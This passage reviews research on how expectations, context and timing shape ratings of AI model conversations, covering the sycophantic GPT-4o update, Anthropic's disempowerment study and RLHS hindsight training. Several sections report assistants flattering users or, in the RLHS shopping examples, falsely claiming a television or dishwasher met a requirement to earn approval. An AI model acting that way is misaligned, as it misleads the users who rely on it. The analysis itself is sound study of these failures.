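These attitudes can change quickly. After five minutes with the AI, people who had wanted to talk to a human rated its emotional support as highly as those who chose the AI had expected to. A user's ratings may therefore differ between her first week and her tenth even if the assistant stays the same.

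### Ratings that depend on what users expect

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, varied expectations at random. They recruited 162 online workers, who each used one of three GPT or three Claude models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. A web page introduced the model by name and gave it scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of participants the page was accurate. For the others it described a stronger or a weaker model than the one they were about to use. These are the average ratings that participants gave before using the model:

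| Model described on the page | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the real one | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| The real one | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Weaker than the real one | 3.96 | 4.79 |

Participants then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to a recruiter and inventing funny acronyms. Afterwards, the ratings of people who had expected a stronger model fell and those of people who had expected a weaker one rose, but the gap didn't fully close. The remaining gap is more striking because two thirds of those who expected too much had the weakest model in its family, while two thirds of those who expected too little had the strongest.

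The researchers' account of the procedure places the first questionnaires before the web page. If that order is correct, the page can't have caused the initial gap in perceived intelligence. But chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand experiments, so the account is probably imprecise about the order.

Stronger models led to better finished work, as scored by GPT-5, but the description on the page had no detectable effect on the work's quality. That quality also didn't predict how a participant's opinion of the model changed. Her opinion improved if the model had met her expectations and if she had become more confident about working with it. Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' evaluations, including preference data, measure how well expectations were managed at least as much as they measure the model.

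That conclusion goes further than the evidence. GPT-5 agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another, but its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.30, and scores that noisy could hide a modest link between quality and opinion. Each participant also rated one named model, so the experiment didn't test what happens when people choose between two unnamed replies. The experiment does give good reason to distrust ratings of a named product.

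Expectations may also have changed the conversations. In the acronym task, people who expected a stronger model sent more and shorter messages and submitted text closer to the model's wording. People who expected a weaker model wrote longer messages and treated it more like a partner. Some of this probably reflects the models themselves, since a weak model gives users more reason to try again. Someone reading the transcript would see an impatient user but wouldn't know that she had been told to expect a better model.

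### When these influences belong in a label

People who read a transcript miss part of what the user experienced, and users' own ratings are also affected by things unrelated to the assistant's replies. Which problem matters more depends on what the label is for.

If the label is meant to show which model or reply is better, developers should keep outside influences from affecting it. Suppose users who knew nothing about two versions of an assistant would rate the old one 3.9 and the new one 3.8, but publicity adds 0.2 to the new one's ratings. The developer will see 4.0 for the new version and 3.9 for the old, and favour the worse one, however many users respond. Assigning users to versions at random without telling them which they have would prevent this. A preference pair made from two unnamed replies in the same chat similarly protects against the effects of the user's mood and her opinion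 of the company. Neither method works fully if users can recognise a model from its style.

Morabito and colleagues suggest measuring users' expectations and accounting for them in the analysis when a developer can't hide the model's identity. But this can overcorrect. A regular user may expect good answers because the assistant has given her good answers before, and correcting for her expectations would then remove some of the assistant's real quality from the results.

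The wording of the question also affects which model users rate higher. In this experiment, users would favour a model they had heard praised if asked how useful it was, but one they had heard criticised if asked whether it was better than expected.

If the label is meant to record how the user feels, it should include feelings with outside causes. A tenant who reports being frightened is giving a correct label even if her landlord caused the fear, and the label could help train an assistant to recognise fear. But the label shouldn't count against the reply she had just received. To find out whether a kind of reply calms people, the developer would have to randomly assign different replies to similar users and compare how they feel afterwards.

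Emotional support is a harder case, because the user's experience is part of what the assistant is meant to improve. Someone who wanted to talk to a person and got an AI may accurately report that she felt poorly supported, even if the same replies would have comforted someone else. The developer could use her rating to teach the assistant when to suggest talking to another person. If the developer used it to penalize the wording of the replies, the assistant would probably learn to avoid phrases that weren't the problem.

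## How the material shown to a judge changes the judgement

A developer can't show a transcript reader how relieved the tenant felt, but can choose what else the reader gets. The reader might see only the assistant's reply, or also the tenant's next message. If the tenant spoke to the assistant, the reader could listen to the recording. The developer could also let the reader question the assistant. Several experiments have varied the material in ways like these while keeping the kind of judge roughly the same.

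### Asking questions or reading the answers

Unlike most judgements of a conversation, the verdict in a Turing test can be checked against a correct answer. A person exchanges messages with an unseen partner, called the witness, and decides whether it is a human or a machine. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) took 500 transcripts from an earlier experiment, half of them with human witnesses. They gave 50 transcripts to each of 109 psychology students, who had to decide, as the original questioner had, whether the witness was a human or a machine.

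The original judges were right 64.8% of the time and the students 48.6%, about the same as guessing. The students recognised humans and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, about as well as the original judges had, but did worse with witnesses based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They judged the most convincing GPT-4 witness to be human 78% of the time, compared with only 58% for real humans.

A live judge can choose her next question to settle a particular doubt. If a witness's slang seems forced, she can ask where he picked it up. A student reading the transcript is limited to the questions the judge asked, which may not help if the student has a different doubt. The live judges could also see how long each answer took.

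We can't attribute the whole 16-point gap to the lost chance to ask questions. The original judges came through social media, while the students took part for course credit and may have read their 50 transcripts quickly. Rathi and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in population could explain part of the drop. A cleaner test would randomly assign people from one pool to ask questions or to read.

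The students were also less accurate on longer transcripts, although these contain more evidence. The original judges could stop as soon as they felt sure, so the short transcripts probably included more obvious giveaways. Chatbot users also decide when to stop, so the length of a chat can reflect how well it was going.

Someone who reads a conversation afterward can't ask the assistant follow-up questions, which matters most for training labels when an answer sounds better than it is. For example, a tenant who got advice about rent could have asked whether it applied in her city, and the assistant's reply might have exposed a gap in the advice. A reader can notice that she didn't ask, but can't see what the assistant would have said.

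### The user's next message

A user's next message often contains a reaction to the previous reply, and it is easy to show to a judge. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, tested how seeing this message affected ratings of 100 replies from conversations about film recommendations. All the raters saw the user's request and the reply, and a random half of the tasks also included the user's next message. Three crowd workers rated each reply in each version from 0 to 100, with a separate task for each of four qualities.

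| Quality | Median score without next message | Median score with it | Kappa without | Kappa with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 71 | 65 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Usefulness | 70 | 56 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Interestingness | 37 | 50 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Quality of explanation | 25 | 22 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

When the workers saw the user's next message, their average scores fell significantly for usefulness and rose significantly for interestingness. They could learn from it that the user had already seen the recommended film or disliked something about it. Without that message, they rated usefulness much as they rated relevance. In one example, a user asked for a light but thought-provoking film, like *Inception* or *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. The reply recommended *The Matrix*, and the user answered that they had wanted films by Christopher Nolan.

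The user's next message also influenced relevance scores, which should not depend on it. Some workers gave an off-topic recommendation a high relevance score because the user accepted it, or a suitable one a low score because the user disliked it. A recommendation for a film the user has already seen is not useful to her, but it may still be a sensible answer to her request. A developer who wants both judgements could ask workers to rate relevance first, then show them the next message and ask about usefulness.

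An early ChatGPT model, gpt-3.5-turbo, did the same tasks. Its usefulness scores didn't change significantly when the next message was included. Their correlation with two experts' ratings of user satisfaction fell from 0.45 to 0.41, while the crowd workers' correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.66. With only 100 replies, some of the workers' improvement could be due to chance. The experts weren't the users either, so closer agreement with them doesn't prove closer agreement with the users. Current models may make better use of the next message.

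Siro and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the next message improves agreement when a request is vague or complicated. Overall, agreement fell for three of the four qualities when workers saw the message. For each quality, the researchers also examined the half of the replies, about 50, on which workers had disagreed most without the message. Between 18 and 25 of these moved into the half with more agreement once workers saw it, but about 25 would have moved anyway if the amount of disagreement had been pure luck. Their account of individual cases is more persuasive, since a message that explains a vague request gives a rater more information for judging the reply.

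Overall agreement may have fallen because workers who saw the user's reaction had to decide how much weight to give it, and careful people can disagree about that. Workers who saw only the request and the reply only had to check whether the film fitted the request.

### The same speech live, on video and on audio

Examiners of spoken English grade to a written standard, so comparing their live scores with scores from recordings can show what a recording leaves out. In *An investigation into double-marking methods*, Nakatsuhara, Inoue and Taylor (2017) compared scores for 36 students who took the IELTS Speaking Test, in which one examiner both conducts the interview and grades it. Of six examiners, three scored the students live, four from audio and four from video, with some scoring in more than one way. The researchers adjusted the average scores for each examiner's severity.

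| Quality | Live | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 5.32 | 5.06 | 4.91 |
| Vocabulary | 5.05 | 5.08 | 4.63 |
| Grammar | 5.05 | 5.09 | 4.63 |
| Pronunciation | 5.29 | 5.27 | 4.85 |
| Overall | 5.22 | 5.16 | 4.81 |

Audio scores were significantly lower than live and video scores on every quality. Live and video scores differed significantly only for fluency. IELTS reports results in half-point steps and rounds down, so the overall averages would become 5 for live and video but 4.5 for audio.

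The drop in grammar scores is surprising, because the audio contains every word the student said. The examiners' comments suggest that they understood students better when they could see the students' lips and hands. One student moved her hands around her waist while describing taekwondo belts, and an examiner said that without the video she might have misunderstood much of the description. An examiner who can't follow a sentence may also mark down its grammar. If so, missing material can affect scores for qualities that don't seem to depend on it.

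Video also changed how examiners interpreted pauses. They could see whether a student was looking for a word or an idea, or hadn't understood the question. But video didn't always help the student. One student's opening sounded natural on audio, but on video the examiner thought it looked rehearsed because she kept glancing at her notes.

The examiners also wrote down reasons for their scores. For grammar, 29% of the live notes mentioned only faults, compared with 40% of the video notes and 47% of the audio notes. For pronunciation, the figures were 25%, 46% and 52%. Examiners working from video therefore recorded more faults than live examiners but gave nearly the same scores. Perhaps running the interview left live examiners less time to notice faults, though the study didn't test this. A developer who counted criticisms in reviewers' comments could wrongly conclude that video reviewers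 were much harsher.

Nakatsuhara and colleagues describe two older studies that help to interpret these results. In 1994, Conlan and colleagues had examiners score interviews live and again from audio, and in 10 of 27 cases the audio score was a full point lower. The same examiner gave both scores, so differences between examiners can't explain the drop. In 1993, Styles found that examiners agreed more closely when scoring from audio than from video. The sound quality was poor and the two groups of students may not have been comparable, but the result resembles Siro and colleagues' finding that agreement was often higher among raters who saw less.

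The 2017 study was small, and its live tests were research sessions rather than real exams. The live examiners also conducted the interviews, so both the examiner's role and the material differed between live and video scoring. Only two examiners scored both audio and video. After the adjustments, one was harsher than expected on video and the other was more lenient.

We can't assume these differences would be the same size in typed chats, because the assistant has no face or gestures for a transcript to leave out. The findings are more relevant to spoken conversations, where a transcript leaves out the pauses and both speakers' voices.

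### What people want from voice assistants

Losing the user's tone of voice matters less if she is only asking for a fact. In *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025), 484 people asked questions aloud and chose between written replies from two unnamed systems at a time, casting 7,500 votes on six systems. The researchers estimated that in 77% of the use, speaking mainly saved effort and conveyed nothing that text would have missed.

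The system that users preferred most converted their speech to text and passed it to a small language model, Llama 3 8B, so the model received no information about their tone of voice. The most common reasons in a sample of 100 explanations were the level of detail (31%) and helpfulness (24%), both of which a transcript reader can judge. But people asked one question at a time and received text, so the study can't show how much the sound of a spoken reply matters or what a longer, more emotional conversation would require.

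The researchers also tested audio models on 20 benchmarks, which use prepared recordings instead of live users. No benchmark's ranking correlated above 0.33 with the users' ranking. Six systems form 15 pairs, so a correlation of 0.33 means that the benchmark and the users ordered about 10 pairs the same way and 5 the opposite way. With so few systems, the figure for any one benchmark is unreliable. The benchmarks also tested different things, such as detecting sarcasm or guessing a speaker's age. They were therefore poor substitutes for users' votes, but the comparison doesn't measure how a human judge's opinion would change if she could only read the conversation.

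### Judges that use what an assistant has built

When an assistant writes a program, a judge can run it as well as read it. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether running the program helps AI judges predict people's preferences. They used 6,858 votes from Code Arena, a site where people request a website or game from two unnamed models, try both results and choose one. Each voter had spent one to ten minutes using the results.

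Given only the code, Google's Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6% of the votes, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a screenshot raised this to 67.6%, and adding a record of an AI agent clicking and typing on each website for up to 30 steps raised it to 69.1%. The total gain of 3.5 points is about 240 votes. The remaining room for improvement is hard to estimate without knowing how often a second person would have voted the same way.

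A reward model trained on such records also improved, from 68.2% to about 70%. But a second AI judge, GPT 5.6 Luna, did no better with the screenshot or the record than with code alone. Chi and colleagues suspect that Luna uses images poorly.

The judge in this test viewed a record of another agent's session rather than operating the websites itself, so its position was similar to that of the students who read Turing-test transcripts. Results were best when the agent looked at the outcome of each action before choosing the next one. They were worse when it planned every step in advance or clicked at random, though even random clicking helped somewhat.

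In a second test, the same agent both explored the games and judged them against a list of requirements, such as the player being able to stand on platforms. Code can look correct even when a feature like this is broken. Playing the game raised the share of broken features the agent identified from 63.0% to 71.1%, while its accuracy on working features barely changed (91.0% and 92.1%).

An AI agent also repaired more of the broken features when it could play the games to check its work. It fixed 75.5% within five attempts, compared with 55.4% when it checked only the code. A stronger AI model decided which repairs had worked, and the advantage remained when that model judged from the code alone.

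Judges can also misjudge a product because they use it badly. Chi and colleagues cite *WebDevJudge*, a 2025 benchmark on which an agent that used the websites did worse than the best judges that only inspected them, because it made mistakes in planning and carrying out its actions. A human reviewer who clicked the wrong button could also blame the website for her own mistake.

### What reviewers gain and lose

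Someone reviewing a finished conversation has time to check things. Some of the workers in Siro and colleagues' study searched the web for films they didn't know. Searching can help a reviewer judge a factual claim, but it can also lead the reviewer to replace the user's opinion with other people's. A few workers called a recommendation useful because the film had good reviews, even though they could see how the user had reacted.

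Reviewers can also compare many conversations, while most users see only their own. GPT-4 judged 36.4% of the Turing-test transcripts correctly when it saw them one at a time, and 58% when it read 50 in a row and could refer back to the earlier ones and its own verdicts. The second figure comes from a single run on a small sample, which may have been easier than average. But the students also became more accurate as they went on, and like GPT-4, they received no feedback.

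Transcripts can contain evidence that human readers miss. Rathi and colleagues tried a statistical test that compares the probability of a witness's messages with that of slightly altered versions. It classified 69% of the transcripts correctly, more than the live judges did. The researchers set the cut-off using the same transcripts, so the test would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Still, the students' poor results can't be due only to information missing from the text.

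A developer can restore some of what a plain transcript loses. Timestamps would show a reviewer how long the user waited for each reply. Slow replies were among the complaints that Chu and colleagues' readers couldn't see. For spoken chats, a recording would restore the tone of voice, if the user agreed to share it.

The chance to ask questions is harder to restore. A developer could give the reviewer a saved copy of the chat and let her continue it, for example by asking the assistant whether its answer depends on where the tenant lives. The reply could show whether the assistant would have corrected itself if challenged. But the tenant never saw that reply, so the developer should record the reviewer's opinion of it separately from her rating of the original conversation.

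## Models trained on immediate and on later judgements

If thousands of people like the tenant tap thumbs-up when an assistant tells them what they hoped to hear, training on those taps will lead it to give more such replies, including some that users later regret following. Anthropic has published data relevant to this risk, and OpenAI has described an update in which this probably happened. One research team has trained similar assistants on judgements made before and after the judge knew the outcome.

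### Approval of risky conversations on Claude.ai

Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant that could lead a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really her own, or act in ways that don't fit her values. They call this disempowerment potential because a transcript rarely shows whether any harm followed. They estimated how common it was from 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025. They studied users' opinions of such conversations in a separate set of 563,612 from October 2024 to November 2025, in which the user had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Thumbs-up made up 79.8% of these clicks.

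Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations in which the problem was unlikely to arise, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. The frequencies below are for the ordinary conversations and come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| What the conversation could distort | What counts as moderate | Moderate | Severe |
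|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant supports a questionable belief or leaves a misperception unchallenged | About 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user regularly lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong | About 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user regularly hands over significant decisions | About 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. This is a lenient test, since a model that rated every conversation "mild" would pass whenever the human hadn't chosen "severe". The figure therefore doesn't show that Opus could tell mild from moderate, the cutoff the researchers used for the thumbs data.

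Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the 79.8% baseline, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. The paper's text doesn't give the size of the difference, but it can't be more than about 20 percentage points because the baseline is already so high.

Timing could explain a little of the higher approval of conversations with disempowerment potential. Average approval was about 78% before June 2025 and 83% from then on, and these conversations also became more common over the period. If they were twice as common in the later months, timing alone would put their approval about one point above the overall average. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area but don't report a comparison within months.

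Approval was well below the baseline when the transcript showed that users had made a value judgement or taken an action that they seemed to recognise as not their own. For example, some users sent a partner or relative a message the assistant had drafted, then came back and wrote that they should have trusted their intuition. But approval stayed above the baseline among users who had apparently adopted a false belief from the conversation.

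The approving and regretful ratings come from different conversations, so these figures don't show users changing their minds. The low ratings are also partly a result of how the cases were selected, since the classifier found many of them by looking for expressions of regret. The result for value judgements is probably based on few conversations, because the researchers found no such case among the 1.5 million ordinary ones.

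The result for beliefs matters more for deciding when to collect labels. A user who never discovers that a belief is false has no reason to lower her rating, however long the developer waits. A delayed rating is better than an immediate one only if the user has learned something in the meantime.

### What thumbs data leave out

Only some users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they may differ from the rest. Suppose assistant X satisfies 700 of 1,000 users and assistant Y satisfies 800. If 5% of X's users click, whether satisfied or not, X gets 35 thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down. Y's satisfied users also click at a rate of 5%, but its failures are more irritating, so 15% of its dissatisfied users click. Y then gets 40 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. Thumbs-up make up 70% of the clicks for X and 57% for Y, although Y satisfied more users.

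Anthropic expects people to give feedback mostly on conversations that were notably good or notably bad. The mix can also change over time. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users have one to report, and other kinds of conversation make up more of the data. This shift could partly explain why approval and disempowerment potential both rose in the same data.

Developers never learn about most later consequences, so an early thumbs-up stays in the data even if the advice later causes harm. A tenant who follows bad advice and receives an eviction notice may go to a lawyer instead of returning to the chat. If she does come back, she will probably start a new conversation, and Sharma and colleagues could only examine conversations one at a time.

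It is also unclear what a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to. Users rate one reply, but the researchers classified everything that came before it and treated the rating as a judgement of the whole conversation. A user might approve of a well-written letter at the end of an exchange whose risky part came much earlier. The data also don't show how she would have rated a different reply at the same point. She might have equally liked one that helped her decide for herself. A preference pair comparing the two replies would have shown which she preferred.

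### A preference model's choices

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model (also called a reward model) would encourage this behaviour in training. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that could prompt a disempowering reply, such as a request to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. The researchers kept the 360 most likely to prompt one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus judged which were disempowering.

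The test used best-of-N sampling, which scores N replies with a preference model and selects the one with the highest score. A larger N gives the preference model more influence over the result. If the model tended to score disempowering replies higher or lower than other replies, their share of the selected replies would rise or fall as N grew. The share did not change substantially with a preference model of Sonnet 4.5's size that Anthropic had trained to be helpful, honest and harmless.

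In one example, a user with a report due had not eaten by one in the afternoon and asked the assistant to decide what she should do. In one reply, the assistant ordered her to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. In the other, it gave much the same advice but added that she knew her situation best and asked what seemed more doable. The preference model scored the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 0.98 corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a person would prefer the first reply.

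That preference is hard to call a mistake, since the user had asked for a decision and both replies told her to eat. The researchers also saw no real difference between some replies that Opus classified differently, and they warn that the true effect may be smaller than the one they measured. The test suggests that this preference model favoured disempowering replies less than users did in their thumbs ratings, but that it would do little to discourage them. The test can't show whether the model's preferences came from users' ratings, because the paper doesn't say whose judgements were used to train it.

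### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-known case in which users' immediate approval may have made an assistant worse. The company finished releasing the update in ChatGPT on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

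OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the next day, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer account on 2 May gave user feedback a more limited role. OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including the added thumbs signal and better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

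Adding a new signal can reduce an existing signal's influence even if the existing signal's scores stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the honest reply gains 0.8 and the flattering one 0.4, so the honest reply scores higher overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the gains are 0.6 and 0.8, and the flattering reply scores higher. OpenAI's account doesn't include the weights, so we can't tell how close the real system was to such a reversal.

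The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between paired replies and patterns of use with those of other users. The results were favourable. But if people tend to approve of flattery in the moment, a test based on their approval will favour a flattering model for the same reason that training did. None of OpenAI's release checks tested specifically for sycophancy.

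Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users liked it. The testers had formed their opinion by talking to the model, so their view was no later or more detached than the users'. But they had used earlier versions extensively and knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave, which probably mattered more in this case than the timing of their judgement.

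OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't report training the same model again without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much of the sycophancy that signal caused. The episode is good evidence that immediate approval can fail to reveal a serious fault, but weaker evidence that training on the thumbs signal caused it.

### Training after the outcome is known

Researchers need to train the same model on different labels to separate the effect of the label from everything else in an update. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with shopping assistants in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). The hindsight labels come from a judge who has seen a simulated outcome of the assistant's advice.

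The researchers divide a person's experience into two phases. In the interaction phase, she talks to the assistant. In the acting phase, she does something with what she has learned, such as buying a product, and lives with the result. What she gains from the advice is the utility of the acting phase:

U = sum over t from k to k + N of γ^t × r(s_t, a_t; θ)

Here k is the moment when the conversation ends and N is the number of later steps that count. At each step, r is the benefit she gets from the state of the world s and her action a, given her preferences θ. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later benefits count for less.

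A customer who rates the assistant at the end of the conversation hasn't experienced the outcome yet, so she has to predict it from what she believes. The researchers define the foresight value as the expected utility under her beliefs, and the hindsight value as the expected utility under the predictions of a separate system, called a world model. The assistant can change the customer's beliefs by talking to her, but it can't change the world model's predictions if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input.

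Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and nobody knows whether the cheapest set has it. A suitable purchase at the lowest price is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the set has 8K, the foresight value of buying it is 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × (−1) = −0.40. If the assistant assures her that it does, and she believes this, the foresight value rises to 1. The assurance doesn't change the television, so a world model that still puts the chance at 30% gives −0.40 as before. An assistant therefore gains by making false promises if its reward comes from foresight, but not if it comes from hindsight.

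In the experiment, language models played all the parts. The procedure for one label had five steps:

1. A simulated customer received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and talked to the chatbots of two stores.
2. After each conversation, the customer chose one of three products or bought nothing.
3. The world model revealed the outcome. With "partial hindsight", the customer learned about the product she had bought. With "oracle hindsight", she learned about all three.
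4. The customer said which store had served her better, which made the two conversations a preference pair.
5. The pairs trained the assistant, either through a reward model and a standard reinforcement learning method called PPO, or directly through DPO.

For comparison, the researchers trained other assistants on labels made without the third step. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and the world model, and the assistants were the much smaller Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They collected 10,000 pairs for training and 1,000 for validation for each task. Both kinds of label are retrospective and come from the same judge, so they differ only in whether the judge was shown the outcome.

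### One television purchase

Liang and colleagues include conversations with two versions of Llama 2 about the same three televisions. The customer needed 8K resolution and wanted the lowest price. The assistants knew each product's price and features, but the customer could learn them only by asking. The researchers assign a utility of −1 to buying a television that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 to buying nothing. The utility of buying a suitable television is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

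| Choice | Price | Resolution | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1,860 | 8K | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| Option B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| Option C | $1,438 | 8K | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |
| Buy nothing | – | – | 0 |

The assistant trained on immediate labels correctly said that A and C had 8K resolution, but then recommended B as the cheapest option with 8K. The customer bought B and was pleased, thinking she had met her requirement for $1,010. The assistant trained with partial hindsight recommended C, and the customer bought it.

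A judge comparing the two conversations before the purchase has good reason to prefer the first, which seems to offer the same feature for $428 less. A judge who knows that B's resolution was never specified should prefer the second, so the label reverses even though the conversations are unchanged.

### Satisfaction and true utility

The table shows the average results for Llama 2 in the shopping task. The researchers converted satisfaction from the usual five-point scale to a scale from −1 to 1.

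| Training method | What the judge knew | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Outcome of the purchase | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | The conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Outcome of the purchase | 0.35 | 0.18 |

On the original scale, 0.97 is about 4.9 out of 5 and 0.41 is about 3.8. A developer who compared the assistants on satisfaction alone would choose the one that left its customers much worse off than if they had bought nothing. An unsuitable purchase scores −1 and every other outcome scores at least 0, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something unsuitable.

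Immediate labels did more damage with PPO than with DPO. DPO trains the assistant only on pairs already collected. In PPO, the assistant keeps writing new replies for the reward model to score, so training has more chances to reinforce false promises that earn reward.

The pattern also appeared when the researchers trained assistants to recommend restaurants and online courses. Training on shopping alone also affected results on unrelated tests. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise false statements, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate labels, but stayed about the same, at 58%, after training on hindsight labels.

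### The test with people

The labels in these experiments came from a language model, so Liang and colleagues also tested two trained versions of Llama 3 8B on people. They recruited 200 online participants, who each received a shopping requirement and could ask an assistant about features and prices. One of the two versions had written the assistant's replies in advance. Participants decided whether to buy a product, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Next, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, and all participants rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

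| Assistant trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate labels | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight labels | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings differ by 0.05, which is well within chance for about 100 people per assistant. The second ratings differ by more than a point. Among people who used the assistant trained on immediate labels, the first rating was not detectably related to the quality of their purchase. The two were significantly related for the other assistant, presumably because it had mostly told its customers the truth.

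This is the clearest evidence so far of how later knowledge affects a rating. The same people rated the same conversation minutes apart, so neither forgetting nor a difference between users and outsiders can explain the drop. The second rating asked a slightly different question, about long-term satisfaction, but that hardly explains why ratings fell for one assistant and not the other.

The study still leaves out many features of real advice. Participants spent about five minutes on a purchase they would never pay for, based on a requirement someone else had chosen. The outcome was a single true-or-false fact. People who didn't buy anything learned nothing new before their second ratings, so those ratings couldn't show whether an assistant had talked them out of a good purchase.

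The evidence that the simulated judge behaved like people is also weak. For each of ten scenarios, the researchers asked 30 people which of two stores they preferred, and the language model agreed with the majority every time. Ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%. Taking the majority also hides how often individual people disagreed.

### What the theorem assumes

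Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight labels approach ideal ones as the judge sees more of what follows. In the proof, a judge compares two experiences with true values R₁ and R₂ after seeing N steps of the aftermath. The chance that she prefers the first lies between the two values of

sigmoid(β × (R₁ − R₂ ± e)), where e = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here β measures how reliably she picks the better experience, and r_max and r_min are the most and the least she can gain in one step. The term e is the largest error the unseen future could cause. If γ is 0.9 and gains vary by at most 1 per step, e is 9 when she sees none of the aftermath, 3.1 when she sees 10 steps of it, 1.1 when she sees 20 and 0.05 when she sees 50. Seeing 50 steps therefore reduces an error that could hide almost any real difference to one that would rarely matter.

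The proof assumes that gains and losses are bounded and that later ones count for less. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the possible error after 50 steps is still about 60. Decisions whose main effects appear years later, such as whether to study law, therefore need a very long period of hindsight.

The judge in the proof also adds up her gains and losses over time and makes only random errors when she compares the totals. People in the memory experiments often gave extra weight to the worst and last moments instead, and showing a judge more of the aftermath wouldn't correct that.

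### Wrong simulations and hidden alternatives

The theorem covers how much of the aftermath a judge sees, but not whether a simulated aftermath is accurate. For simulations, Liang and colleagues argue separately that even an inaccurate world model makes the same errors whatever the assistant tells the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading her. Their results give this some support. When Llama 2 7B served as its own world model, it predicted outcomes less accurately than the 70-billion-parameter model, but PPO training still produced a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger model and −0.71 without hindsight.

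But an assistant can learn to give bad advice without learning to mislead. If the world model wrongly predicts that landlords usually repair the boiler when tenants stop paying, the assistant will earn reward for recommending that tenants withhold rent. Because this error is systematic, more simulated labels would only make the assistant more confident in the advice. In the shopping task, the world model was unlikely to make such errors because it only had to compare a requirement with a list of features. To judge the advice to the tenant, it would have to predict her landlord's behaviour and perhaps a court's.

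Keeping the conversation away from the world model would also be harder. The simulation needs the tenant's location and the terms of her lease, which she may have mentioned only in the chat. The developer would have to pass on the facts she gave without the assistant's claims about them.

Partial hindsight has a different weakness, which Liang and colleagues illustrate with a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them and cost $950, and option B had them and cost $770. Option C cost $584, but its rack type wasn't specified. The assistant trained on immediate labels said that A and C had adjustable racks, and the customer bought C. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that only A had them, and the customer bought A instead of the cheaper B, with a utility of 770 / 950 = 0.81.

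The second assistant had also told its customer something false. She learned that her dishwasher met the requirement, but she would never learn that she could have saved $180. Oracle hindsight would have revealed the missed saving in the simulation. In real life, people seldom learn how the alternatives would have turned out, so a satisfied user can overlook the same fault even when rating the conversation later.

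### Waiting for real outcomes

A developer could avoid simulation errors by asking users what actually happened. But the developer would have to wait, since a landlord may take weeks to respond and a court may take months. By then, the developer may have replaced the model that gave the advice, and the user may have forgotten much of the conversation. Hindsight bias can also make an unlucky result look predictable.

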